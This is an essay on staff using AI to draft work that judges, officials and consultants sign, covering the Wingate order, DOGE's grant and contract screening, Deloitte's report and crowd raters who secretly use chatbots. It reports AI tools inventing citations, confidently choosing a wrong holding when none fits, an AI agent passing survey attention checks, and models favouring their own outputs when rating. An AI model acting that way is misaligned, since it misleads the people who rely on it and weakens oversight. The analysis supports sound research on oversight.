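In his letter, Wingate also defends the word "clerical". He writes that it meant staff had failed to confirm some information, not that there were errors in "core legal reasoning" or in the result. Rob McDuff, the plaintiffs' lawyer, made a similar point when the case reached the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals, which covers Mississippi, in August 2026. Vance and Bose (2026) report in *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban* that McDuff agreed the errors were serious but said "it's not as if AI told Judge Wingate to grant" the order.

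Judge Jerry Smith, who was hearing the appeal, was unconvinced. Legal Tech Monitor's *5th Circuit weighs reassignment after judge used AI to draft ruling* (2026) quotes Smith asking whether anyone could be confident that the made-up names and statements "didn't infect his ultimate reasoning".

McDuff's argument works if Wingate had decided to block the law before the clerk began writing. The clerk would then have been explaining a decision already made, much as a Supreme Court opinion explains a vote already taken. The corrected order is some evidence for this, because it still blocked the law after most of the inventions were removed. The evidence isn't strong, since a judge who has publicly suspended a state law has an obvious reason not to reverse course three days later.

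If the draft came first, Smith's worry is hard to dismiss. To get a restraining order, plaintiffs must show that they would probably suffer serious harm without one. Cancelled university programmes are evidence of harm, and declarations from the people affected often are too. A judge who read about both in a clerk's draft might reasonably have found the case for the order stronger than it was.

Wingate hasn't said which came first. A dated instruction to the clerk might show the order, but the secrecy of deliberation protects that kind of document. The dispute over the Yukos assistant ran into the same difficulty.

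### The Fifth Circuit's ruling

On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit decided the appeal, *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, No. 25-60496. The appeal was against a preliminary injunction, which Wingate had granted a few weeks after the faulty July order to block the law for longer. The court cancelled the injunction, so Mississippi can enforce the law again while the case continues, and ordered the district's chief judge to reassign the case to another judge. It did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

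Judge Smith's opinion, which Judge Kurt Engelhardt joined, is unusually harsh. Smith refers to "extraordinarily grave errors" and calls the proceedings before Wingate "a botch job, to say the least". He also notes that the *Cousins* case, which reporters had publicly questioned more than a year earlier, doesn't exist.

The Fifth Circuit regards taking a case away from a judge as an extraordinary power that it rarely uses. It has two tests for doing so, and the panel found that this case met both. But besides the invented material, the panel also criticized what it considered misreadings of Supreme Court precedent, so the ruling is poor evidence of what an appeals court would do about a judge whose clerk's chatbot had invented a few facts but whose legal reasoning was otherwise sound.

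Smith also wrote that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had ignored and manipulated the law to suit a policy agenda. This goes beyond the known facts. Wingate admitted only that a clerk had used Perplexity to compile docket information, and the panel relied on that account to explain the errors. Nobody outside chambers knows whether the legal argument came from the judge, the clerk or the tool. The joke still illustrates the problem, because a reader who doesn't know which of them produced the argument can blame whichever one they prefer.

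The panel imposed no sanction. Robinson contrasts this with lawyers, who may face financial penalties or professional discipline for filing fabricated citations. Wingate's letter doesn't name the clerk and reports no consequence beyond "appropriate action". Whoever is legally answerable for such an order, in practice much of the harm fell on the parties. The plaintiffs lost their injunction and have to start again before a new judge, though they might have lost it on the law alone.

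The third judge, Catharina Haynes, joined only the final paragraph, which cancels the injunction, returns the case to the district court and orders the reassignment. She stressed in a separate three-sentence opinion that teachers must remain free to teach students not to discriminate, as Title VII, the federal law against discrimination at work, sets out. All three judges agreed that Wingate should not continue with the case, but only two adopted the criticism of how the orders came about.

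### A Brazilian case

Staff AI use had already caused trouble for a judge in Brazil. In November 2023 the country's National Council of Justice, which supervises the conduct of judges, began investigating a federal judge in the state of Acre over a ruling that cited false precedents. It attributed them to the Superior Court of Justice, one of Brazil's highest courts. The judge called this a mere mistake and blamed a heavy workload and a staff member who had helped with the draft.

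The Brazilian judge gave an explanation similar to those of Neals and Wingate, but had to give it to a body with disciplinary powers. The two American judges explained themselves publicly in response to a senator's inquiry, about three months after they withdrew their rulings. By then, Wingate had formally refused to give the state an explanation.

### Why so few cases come to light

If the survey's 39.8% held for all 1,738 judges on the researchers' list, staff in nearly 700 chambers would be using AI for legal research. The two admitted failures in the summer of 2025 are few by comparison, which could mean that the practice is very safe or that most failures never become known. We can't tell which from the known cases, because a failure becomes known only after several unlikely things have happened.

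An error made by court staff using AI becomes known only if an outsider can recognise it. Outsiders can recognise invented precedents, but usually not missing precedents or slanted summaries. The known cases therefore make invention look like the main danger of staff using AI, but it may only be the easiest one to see.

Someone then has to find out that AI was involved. Even Frohock, who had studied such errors, hesitated to attribute Wingate's to AI. Without Grassley's letter, the official explanation for the Mississippi order might still be "clerical errors".

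Both judges said that the draft had skipped the usual review, but this doesn't show that the usual review works or that misfiled drafts are the main problem. If review normally removes invented citations, the public will see them only in drafts that skipped it. The same review could be missing omissions and slanted summaries every week, and the resulting orders would look normal.

The reported cases also leave out AI's successes. If a clerk uses an AI tool to find a precedent that both sides missed, the ruling improves, but nobody outside chambers will hear about it. The reported cases also don't show that chambers with AI make more mistakes than chambers without it, since clerks misread and misquoted case law long before chatbots existed. A fair comparison would require checking a random sample of orders against their case files and knowing which ones AI had helped to prepare.

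The litigants in both known American cases also had unusually capable lawyers. A state attorney general's office found the errors within two days in one case, and a company's defence lawyers found them in the other. Prisoners without lawyers would be much less likely to catch such errors.

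## Does the signer's review catch errors in AI-assisted drafts?

After the faulty Mississippi order, Judge Wingate required a second law clerk to check every draft before he sees it. The value of that check depends partly on how careful the second clerk is and partly on whether the two clerks tend to miss the same errors.

### What a second reader adds

Suppose each clerk misses 20% of the errors in a draft. If their misses are independent, the second clerk is as likely to catch an error that the first one missed as any other, and 4% of errors survive both readings (0.2 × 0.2). More survive if an error that gets past one clerk tends to get past the other. For a miss rate *m* and a correlation *r* between the clerks' misses, the surviving share is

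*m*² + *r*·*m*(1 − *m*).

The first term is what two independent readers would leave, and the second is what the correlation adds.

| Correlation, *r* | Errors that survive both readings | Share of the first clerk's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 16% | 20% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

At *r* = 0.5, the two clerks together miss more errors than one clerk who misses 10% of them, so a court might do better to give a single clerk more time.

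Misses correlate if the second clerk skims passages because the first has already approved them, or if both clerks use the same checking tool, since neither will find an error that the tool can't detect. Some errors are also fluent and plausible enough to fool most readers, so the clerks will miss the same ones even if they never speak to each other. Suppose both clerks catch the three-quarters of errors that are obvious, and each independently misses 80% of the rest. Each clerk then misses 20% of all errors and both miss 16%, so *r* is 0.75.

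A test of AI reviewers shows that a second reader can catch errors the first misses, but that some errors can get past every reader. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review the papers. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. Litvak didn't count false alarms, which would matter to a busy court.

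People may also fail to notice that two opinions aren't independent. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists treated an AI system's predictions and their own information as statistically independent when they were not. A judge could make the same mistake by counting a clerk's agreement with a chatbot as a second opinion, when the clerk had only read the chatbot's answer and found it convincing.

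### How often legal AI gets the law wrong

Many discussions of legal AI still cite *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), which tested leading legal research products. Those products hallucinated on 17–33% of queries, according to the summary in Demir's *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). The figure is now mainly of historical interest.

The best current models have almost stopped inventing statutes. *NitiBench+* (2026) tests models on questions from Thai court cases and checks every section of law they cite. Answering from memory in autumn 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections and invented none, and Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940. The worst of the 33 models invented 53% of the sections it cited, so the risk of invented citations in a draft depends heavily on which tool an intern uses.

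Case law may be harder, because there are far more cases than statutes. For *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), Liu, Stammbach and Henderson asked eight generations of ChatGPT models to draft legal documents, and checked more than 8,000 citations. The share that were fake or attached the wrong name to a real case fell from around 25% in early models to 1.23% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. At that rate, a draft with 20 citations would contain more than one bad citation on average. The rise is a reason not to assume that newer models do better, though they may well.

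All such rates depend on the database researchers check against. In an extreme example, the 2026 study *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* scored the same AI text against two versions of a national legal registry. The measured rate of invented citations was 15–21% with the first version and 0.1–1.1% with the fuller one. Most of the supposed inventions were real law missing from the first version.

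A model can find real law and still misapply it. In *NitiBench+*, the best model with a search tool scored 7.78 out of 10. Even when given the sections that the court had relied on, the five best models scored only 7.58 to 8.04, so most of the lost marks came from applying the law rather than finding it.

A judge who banned AI research wouldn't necessarily get better memos. In Vals AI's *VLAIR*, four AI products answered 200 US legal research questions in July 2025, and 78–81% of their answers were accurate. Their overall scores, which also counted the quality of the sources, were 74–78%, compared with 69% for lawyers working without generative AI. Vendors could withdraw a product before publication, which may have raised the AI scores.

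### Are the remaining errors harder to see?

Real cases cited for points they don't support are probably harder to catch than invented cases, because a reader can expose an invented case by looking it up but has to read a real one to learn that it doesn't support the draft. Demir cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations. In 933 of them, somebody had cited a real authority for a point it doesn't support. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) gave the example of asking an AI tool whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity. The tool gave a reasonable-sounding answer and cited a case, but the case didn't support it.

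Demir's own experiment suggests how such errors arise. Each question quoted a passage from a court opinion and asked which of several holdings, or legal rulings, the passage was citing. In 1,670 questions, Demir had replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case and offered "none of these" as an option. The six generative models still picked a holding in 38–86% of those questions. They were mostly small models on low reasoning settings, so stronger ones would probably do better. But a chatbot that behaves this way will give a clerk the closest case even when none fits.

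Errors can also be sparse. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested systems that retrieve legal texts before answering. The best system made at least one unsupported claim in 8% of its answers about a civil code and 20% of its answers about the EU's data protection regulation. Its answers about the regulation contained about 18 claims on average, and half of the answers with errors had only one unsupported claim. A reviewer may therefore have to find a single unsupported claim in an otherwise sound answer.

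It is harder still to spot when a draft uses a version of a law that is too old or too recent for the case. *NitiBench+* gives the example of a Thai bankruptcy provision that protects good-faith buyers. An amendment removed that protection from some buyers by changing one cross-reference. A model that applies the current text to an older case can quote the section accurately and still reach the wrong result. A clerk who checks the quotation against today's code will find that it matches.

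AI can help check drafts. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and had AI agents search legal databases for them. An agent using GPT-5 caught 84% of the errors, including 95% of altered quotations and 83% of misstated holdings. It caught only 53% of wrong page numbers, because many page numbers are available only in commercial databases. About six in ten of its warnings were false alarms, and the share would probably be higher in ordinary drafts, which contain fewer errors than the test excerpts did. An agent using Claude Opus 4.8 raised far fewer false alarms but caught only 63% of the errors. Two clerks relying on the same agent would miss the same wrong page numbers and the same misstated holdings, which are more serious.

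### Do people catch the errors?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which Gaube and colleagues cite, Ben Green argued that people often fail to catch errors when they check an algorithm's output, so a policy that relies on their oversight can make a flawed system seem safe when it isn't. Green wrote before ChatGPT, mainly about systems that produce scores or predictions, so later evidence about written drafts is a useful test of the argument.

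An experiment with police reports comes closest to the situation of a judge who doesn't know that a clerk used AI. Adams et al. gave 92 police supervisors a selection of 80 reports without saying which ones officers had written with an AI tool. The supervisors averaged about 22 years' experience approving reports, but were no better than chance at telling which ones involved AI. The tool worked only from a transcript, so it left out anything the transcript didn't contain. The supervisors rated its reports as less accurate and less complete than the others, yet approved about 22% of both groups.

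This supports Green, since the supervisors seem to have noticed some of the weakness without acting on it. They turned down more than three-quarters of all the reports, so they weren't careless. The difference in accuracy ratings was also only one of several comparisons, and the supervisors' overall quality ratings showed no difference. The ACLU of Oregon quotes Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer who co-wrote the study, as saying he considers the accuracy result the most important.

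Other experiments test whether telling reviewers that AI did the work helps them catch errors, by giving them identical work and changing only the label. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed education experts student work with a deliberately wrong mark, which they attributed either to a person or to AI. According to Monash University's *AI blind spot*, the more than 1,300 teachers who took part were significantly less likely to correct an unfairly harsh mark if they believed AI had given it.

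In the preliminary paper *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) asked 1,261 human resources and finance managers to review five documents with built-in errors. The documents were labelled as the work of an AI tool, an "AI employee" or a human employee. On average, the label made no statistically significant difference. But among the 23% of managers whose organisations list AI agents on their organisational charts, the "AI employee" label reduced the share of errors caught by 7 percentage points, or 16%. These figures imply that managers in this group caught only about 44% of the errors when they thought an AI tool had written the documents.

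Those managers also asked for further review 22 percentage points more often when the work came from an "AI employee". This is worrying because they checked less well themselves, and the next reviewer may assume that they checked properly. The result comes from one subgroup, so it needs repeating.

Programmers seem less affected by labels. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026) found that an AI label didn't change how reviewers rated code or the person who submitted it, although some reviewers may not have noticed the label. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, disclosure may have slightly helped authors who were editing abstracts. Reviewers accepted 77% of the edited AI abstracts when the authors knew about the AI and 71% when they didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. Telling a judge that AI was involved may therefore not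 improve the review, and the teachers' results suggest that it could sometimes make it worse. Telling the judge which tool the clerk used, what it was used for, and which sources the clerk had already read would probably help more.

### Lawyers and judges who use AI themselves

Trials in legal work are more encouraging, but they mostly test people using AI rather than people reviewing someone else's AI-assisted draft. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned law students to work with Vincent AI (which retrieves legal sources), with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, or without AI. LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve work quality and efficiency* (2025) reports that 127 students completed six assignments and that both tools substantially improved quality in four of them. Vincent AI did this without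 introducing more hallucinations. Both tools are now old. The students also did the assignments themselves, so they knew the material better than a judge who sees only a finished draft.

Another trial with about 100 law students shows that reviewing a draft can also make it worse. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that students with weak memos often improved them when they used AI to revise, but strong memos sometimes got worse. The formula for two readers doesn't account for errors that a reader adds, and a second clerk who runs a good draft through a chatbot may add some.

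In the largest experiment, reported in *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to three groups. The first got an AI assistant called JudgeGPT and training in its use, the second got JudgeGPT with only general technology training, and the third got only the general training. Courts with more judges from the first group resolved more cases, with an increase of 6.3% at the median level of exposure. Appeals fell slightly, and the quality of the writing did not decline.

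Widespread AI use didn't visibly damage the courts' work, which counts against the most pessimistic reading of Green. But Mehmood and colleagues didn't test whether judges caught the assistant's errors, and appeals are an imperfect measure of those errors because parties often don't notice omissions. The experiment also didn't put a clerk between the assistant and the judge. An experiment in which judges review clerks' drafts containing planted AI errors would answer the question most directly, but none seems to have been published.

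Public opinion may not push courts to review more carefully. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people about sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants considered an algorithm's decisions less fair than a person's. Overall, the gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even minimally, but among Black liberals it only narrowed. A court that barely checks its AI-assisted drafts could therefore look about as fair as one that checks them thoroughly. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) makes a related criticism, that AI companies present the user as in control of an AI agent and therefore responsible for it.

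### Which kinds of review have evidence behind them?

Some evidence, mainly from experiments with AI, supports using independent second readers. In Demir's study, accepting a model's answer only if a model of a different type agreed halved the number of wrong citations but sent more questions to a person. The second reader has to differ from the first. In chambers, the second clerk could research the question before opening the first clerk's draft. This would take longer, but it is one of the few checks that might reveal a missing precedent. The clerk in the judges' survey who recognised ten invented cases had already done the research.

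Attaching sources has a strong rationale and some indirect evidence. Wingate's rule that staff must print every cited case stops invented cases, and it also makes misstated holdings easier to find if somebody reads the printouts. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists performed better when given patient information that the AI system lacked, but not, on average, when given the AI's predictions. By analogy, a judge may gain more from the underlying documents than from another opinion on the draft. However, printouts can't show what the clerk never found. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) proposes pointing reviewers to likely omissions as well as unsupported claims.

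Training might reduce how many errors reviewers have to catch. In Pakistan, training judges in the specific AI tool they used shifted their use towards improving and summarising text and away from open-ended legal questions, whose answers are harder to verify. Mehmood and colleagues measured this change in the judges' chat logs, which are better evidence than a survey of their intentions.

Requiring signers to give reasons is less certain to help. Wiles and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people examine information more carefully when they expect someone to evaluate their judgement. But a judicial opinion already consists of reasons, and the clerk may have written them. The requirement would therefore have to cover information that isn't in the draft, such as which cited cases the judge read and what the judge changed as a result. It is an open question whether this helps judges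 catch more errors.

Reviewers become harder to motivate as AI improves. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon showing that keeping reviewers vigilant costs more when errors are rare. Suppose a clerk needs ten minutes to check a citation. If 6.57% of citations are bad, the clerk finds one about every two and a half hours. If one in a thousand is bad, finding one takes about 167 hours, or a month of full-time work, and the clerk may stop looking before then.

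Planting errors in drafts could give reviewers something to find and would measure how many they catch. If each of two clerks missed 10 of 50 planted errors and both missed the same 6, the court would know that 12% survive both reviews and that *r* is about 0.5. Researchers already use planted errors to measure reviewers, but that doesn't establish that planting errors makes reviewers more careful. The planted errors would also have to resemble real ones, including omissions, or the clerks would only get better at finding fake citations. Someone would also have to remove every planted error before the order went out, and there is a serious risk of one being left in where an early draft can reach the docket by mistake.

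## Where else do staff run AI for someone who signs?

Government officials, consultants and AI companies also sign work that someone else did with an AI tool. The fullest record comes from a lawsuit over cancelled US government grants. The judge made officials hand over the kind of working papers that courts and arbitrators keep secret in their own work.

### The cancelled humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds historians, museums and libraries, among others. In early April 2025, the government cancelled more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. This was the largest mass termination of grants in the agency's history, according to Colleen McMahon, the federal judge in New York who heard the grantees' lawsuits (*Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

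Two outsiders, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, did much of the selecting. They worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit. In March, the American Council of Learned Societies, one of the plaintiffs, published evidence that includes testimony about how DOGE used ChatGPT to look for "DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion) programs" (ACLS, 2026). Fox gave ChatGPT short descriptions of grants and asked whether each related at all to DEI, without defining the term. He told it to begin with yes or no and give a brief explanation in fewer than 120 characters.

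The words "at all" set a very low bar. ChatGPT answered yes for a museum's new heating and air-conditioning system, on the grounds that better preservation would give diverse audiences more access to the collection. The spreadsheet column shows the same yes whether a grant is mainly about DEI or only faintly connected to it, and an explanation of 120 characters, about twenty words, is too short to show the difference.

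Many of the grants would probably have been cancelled whatever ChatGPT answered. According to the complaint in *Am Council of Learned Socs. v. McDonald* (2026), Fox and Cavanaugh cancelled the grants they had identified through AI searches and then most of the agency's other open grants.

The termination letters carried the name of Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman. The complaint, which relies on accounts from current and former staff, alleges that Fox and Cavanaugh themselves emailed the letters to nearly 1,500 grantees. It also alleges that McDonald told staff the next day that DOGE had written the letters and that he hadn't known the full scope of the cancellations. McDonald had earlier written to the DOGE staff that many grants on one of their lists looked harmless but that the decision was theirs.

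This is nearly the reverse of a judge's chambers, where the clerk often knows the case better than the judge. McDonald had been the NEH's general counsel for years and surely knew its grants better than two newcomers using a chatbot, but he deferred to them because of their political backing. Aghion and Tirole's model doesn't cover a superior who is informed and defers anyway. More information about the AI tool might not have helped McDonald much, since he already doubted some of the choices.

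The arrangement was hidden from the grantees, who could not tell from the acting chairman's letter who had chosen their grants or how. McDonald knew who the operators were, whatever he knew about their use of ChatGPT.

### How the record came out

The government at first produced only 23 documents from the NEH to explain some 1,400 cancellations. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, McMahon ruled in December 2025 that this wasn't the "whole record" that administrative law requires. She pointed to missing material such as a shared spreadsheet edited by officials from several agencies, and email attachments that were the actual basis for the final approvals. She also refused to let the government shield NEH officials and DOGE staff from questioning under oath.

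The government produced about 3,700 documents in January 2026. It withheld another 96 as privileged, but McMahon ordered it to produce them all. Russia got nothing comparable about the Yukos tribunal's assistant, mostly because the law requires an American agency, but not a tribunal, to defend its decision on the materials it actually used. Even so, the grantees needed a lawsuit and almost a year to learn what the prompt was.

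McMahon ruled for the grantees on 7 May 2026. She held that the cancellations violated the First Amendment by discriminating based on viewpoint, and equal protection by classifying grants by race, sex, religion and similar characteristics. She also held that Congress had not given DOGE authority to revoke the grants. Her injunction requires the government to rescind the cancellations and bars it from giving the money to anyone else.

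The government appealed to the Second Circuit Court of Appeals on 6 July. In August McMahon ordered the government to set aside 2.5% of the grant payments for the plaintiffs' possible legal fees, which she won't decide until the appeals are over. The case was still open in late August 2026.

### Contracts at Veterans Affairs

DOGE also used AI at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which provides health care to former members of the US military. The evidence comes from journalists and members of Congress, and it leaves a large gap between what the tool recommended and what the department did.

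In 2025 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of health care or government, had quickly built a tool to find contracts the department could do without. The tool labelled more than 2,000 contracts "MUNCHABLE". It valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. An official who used those figures to choose which contracts to review closely would have chosen the wrong ones.

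Lavingia told the model to flag anything that wasn't "directly supporting patient care". ProPublica explained that neither he nor the model had the knowledge to apply that test, and the tool flagged a contract for the department's internet connection. The model also processed only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, a few pages of what may be a very long document, so it missed any description of a medical service that came later. Lavingia acknowledged that "mistakes were made", and he published his instructions to the model, so outside experts could point out these faults without a court order.

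Nobody outside the government can say how many contracts the department cancelled because of the tool. ProPublica reported that Democratic staff of the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs had identified 655 cancelled contracts, dozens more than the department had listed. Some of those may be contracts that the tool never flagged. The department clearly kept most of the contracts that the tool did flag, which is some evidence that people reviewed the output, though not that they reviewed it well.

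The contractors, the veterans who used their services and Congress were among those not told about the use of AI. GIJN's *From the Panama Papers to the Epstein Files*, from a network of investigative journalists, describes AI's prominent part in choosing contracts as undisclosed. According to ProPublica, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King asked the department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, to investigate both the cancellations and the use of AI.

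The operators in both agencies differed from law clerks in whom they answered to. A judge hires and instructs a clerk, and can dismiss one who ignores the instructions. DOGE placed its staff inside agencies that hadn't recruited them, to carry out a programme set elsewhere. Clerks are also trained in law, so they can spot a chatbot's bad legal answer if they check. An engineer without medical knowledge could have read every contract in full and still not known which ones patients needed.

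### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

A government that commissions advice adds a company to the chain. In late 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review the system that penalises jobseekers on benefits who miss their obligations. The report the department published in July 2025 didn't mention generative AI.

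Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic who studies health and welfare law, noticed that the report cited academic works that didn't exist. It also attributed a made-up quotation to a judge in a case about "robodebt", an unlawful government scheme that used automated calculations to claim money from people on benefits. Rudge caught these because he knew the field. The officials who accepted the report either didn't look up the references or didn't recognise what was wrong with them.

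A corrected version appeared in October. It disclosed that the work had involved a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and it listed 127 references, down from 141. Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department maintained that the report's substance and recommendations hadn't changed.

That may be true, since a review of a computer system can rest on interviews and technical analysis as well as on academic literature. But Rudge pointed out that Deloitte had in places replaced one invented reference with several real ones. If the original claim had rested on a particular source, the correction would have named that source. Finding new support afterwards suggests that the claim came first. There is much the same reason to doubt Judge Wingate's defence that the errors in the Mississippi order hadn't touched its core reasoning.

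The report's readers had to judge the advice without knowing that Deloitte had used AI to prepare it. It is less clear whether the AI use was also hidden from the department. According to the corrected version, the department held the licence for the tool and hosted it on its own cloud service. The department may therefore have had an audit log, or the means to keep one, even though the report its officials read never mentioned the tool. The correction disclosed which software was used, but not who had used it or whether the partners in charge had known.

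Deloitte's staff resemble law clerks more than DOGE's do, because the firm selects, trains and supervises them. But the firm sells its work under its own name, and its client can ask for money back. Litigants who receive a defective ruling have no such contract with the judge or clerk. The refund was still a weak sanction, because the department found no fault until an unpaid outsider checked the references.

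### The people who rate AI output

AI companies also depend on human judgements that they mostly don't see being made. To train a chatbot, a developer commonly shows a paid rater two answers to the same question and asks which is better. The developer collects many thousands of these choices, trains a second model to predict them, and uses the predictions to train the chatbot to give answers that people prefer. Developers also use raters to test finished models. In those tests, the ratings are the human check on the system, and the developer publishes the results in its own name.

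A rater who earns a fixed sum per task has a reason to paste the question into a chatbot. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West tested for this in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They paid 44 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to shorten summaries of medical research. They trained a classifier to tell human summaries from ChatGPT's and recorded keystrokes to see whether workers had typed or pasted their text. They estimated that workers had used a language model for 33–46% of the summaries.

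That figure is dated. It came from 46 summaries written on one platform a few months after ChatGPT's release, and chatbots are especially good at summarizing. A larger follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, put the share at about 30% when workers had no instructions about AI. Asking workers not to use AI and making it inconvenient, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the share by about half. Summaries from workers who had been asked not to use AI also contained fewer of the essential keywords, so a developer that stops workers from using AI may get worse work.

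Later research supports this. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025), Zhang, Xu and Alvero found that 34% of participants recruited through Prolific, another online platform, said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended questions. The true share could be higher, since some people won't admit it.

All three figures concern writing. A rater who only clicks on answer A or answer B writes no text for a classifier to examine and has nothing to paste, so it is much harder to estimate what share of preference ratings comes from a model.

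Countermeasures are also becoming less effective. Disabling copy and paste works against a person who moves text between two windows, but not against an AI agent that reads the screen and operates the browser. *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, the trick questions researchers use to catch careless or automated participants. Developers can still mix in comparisons that models tend to get wrong and people get right, but must replace them as models improve.

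### What a borrowed rating costs the developer

A model's ratings can be accurate. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli reported in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (2023) that the chatbot classified tweets and news articles more accurately than Mechanical Turk workers did. Developers also use AI ratings openly in training, where they know which model produced a rating and can test it against human ratings. That test is unreliable if the ratings they believe are human also came from a model.

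Suppose a developer wants to know whether an AI grader can replace some of its raters, and the grader agrees with people's own judgments 70% of the time. If 30% of the raters secretly copy their answers from the grader, the measured agreement is 0.7 × 70% + 30%, or 79%. The higher figure gives the developer a reason to employ fewer people, even though the grader is no better.

Extra raters also help less when they use the same model. If three raters are each wrong 20% of the time, independently, a majority vote between two answers is wrong about 10% of the time. If two of the three instead give the answer of the same model, which is also wrong 20% of the time, that answer always wins, so the developer has paid for three raters and the majority is still wrong 20% of the time. The raters will also agree more often, which usually counts as a sign of good data.

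The model's preferences may then pass into the next model. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that language models tend to score their own text higher than other text that people consider equally good. A chatbot trained on such ratings would learn to write text that a chatbot rates highly, and the developer would record the ratings as human preferences. How far this has happened in commercial models is unknown, partly because developers seldom publish their raw ratings.

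The rater is hidden here, often from the developer as well as the public. A developer may buy ratings from a contractor that recruits through a platform, and see only an account number beside each answer. A judge picks a clerk, works with that clerk for a year and can ask how a memo was written. A developer who has only an account number can't ask the rater how an answer was produced, and a rater who expects to lose the account for using AI has good reason to hide it.

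OpenAI's arrangement for its InstructGPT model, however, was closer to a judge's chambers than to Mechanical Turk. OpenAI reported in 2022 that it had hired about 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test, and stayed in touch with them during the project. This costs more per rating, but it lets the developer notice when a contractor's answers change and ask why.

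## Who is answerable in law for a decision that staff and AI prepared?

The law nearly always treats a decision by a judge or an official as the signer's own, whoever prepared it. Courts developed this principle for human staff, long before chatbots, and they ask surprisingly little about what the signer did before signing. Someone who gets a bad decision has to rely on the law, whereas an AI company can drop a contractor that gives it bad ratings.

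### The one who decides must hear

In June 1933 the US Secretary of Agriculture set the maximum fees that agents at the Kansas City stockyards could charge for buying and selling livestock. The law required a "full hearing" first. An examiner took the testimony and an acting secretary heard the lawyers' arguments, but the Secretary signed the order. The agents alleged that the Secretary had neither heard nor read any of the evidence, and knew about the case only from private conversations with department employees.

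In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Secretary of Agriculture's order would be invalid if an assistant had considered the evidence and arguments but the Secretary had not. The Court wrote that "the one who decides must hear." It left open whether the Secretary could delegate such a decision to an assistant. If he could, the assistant would have to make the order as well as conduct the hearing.

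In the order, the Secretary claimed "careful consideration of the entire record". The U.S. Supreme Court refused to treat this statement as proof, because officials could then satisfy the law "by mere assertion". But it accepted that competent subordinates could sift and analyse the evidence for the Secretary. This assumes the Secretary has some idea of how competent they are, which is hard to judge if a chatbot did the sifting and nobody told the Secretary.

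The dispute returned to the Court three more times. In 1938 the justices struck down the order for procedural defects, but added that courts should not "probe the mental processes of the Secretary". The Secretary issued a new order in 1939, and the agents challenged it. At the trial their lawyers questioned the Secretary at length about how much of the record he had studied and what he had discussed with subordinates. They emphasised that he had disregarded a memo from an official who had read the proposed order and raised points in the agents' favour.

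In 1941 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the new order and ruled that this questioning should never have happened. Justice Felix Frankfurter compared the Secretary to a judge and wrote that questioning a judge this way "would be destructive of judicial responsibility".

American officials in this position therefore have a duty to consider the case themselves, but the losing party ordinarily can't ask them whether they did. The 1941 rule against such questioning has the same justification as the secrecy of judges' deliberations, and it isn't absolute. In the humanities grants case, Judge McMahon let the grantees question officials under oath. But the grantees had already shown that the official record was incomplete, and a party who suspects only that an aide used a chatbot will usually have much less evidence.

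### In Britain, the official acts as the minister

British law avoids the question in *Morgan* by treating a government department as if it were the minister. During the Second World War the government requisitioned a factory owned by a company called Carltona. The company objected that an assistant secretary in the ministry had made the decision, and that one of the Commissioners of Works, who held the power by law, should have made it personally.

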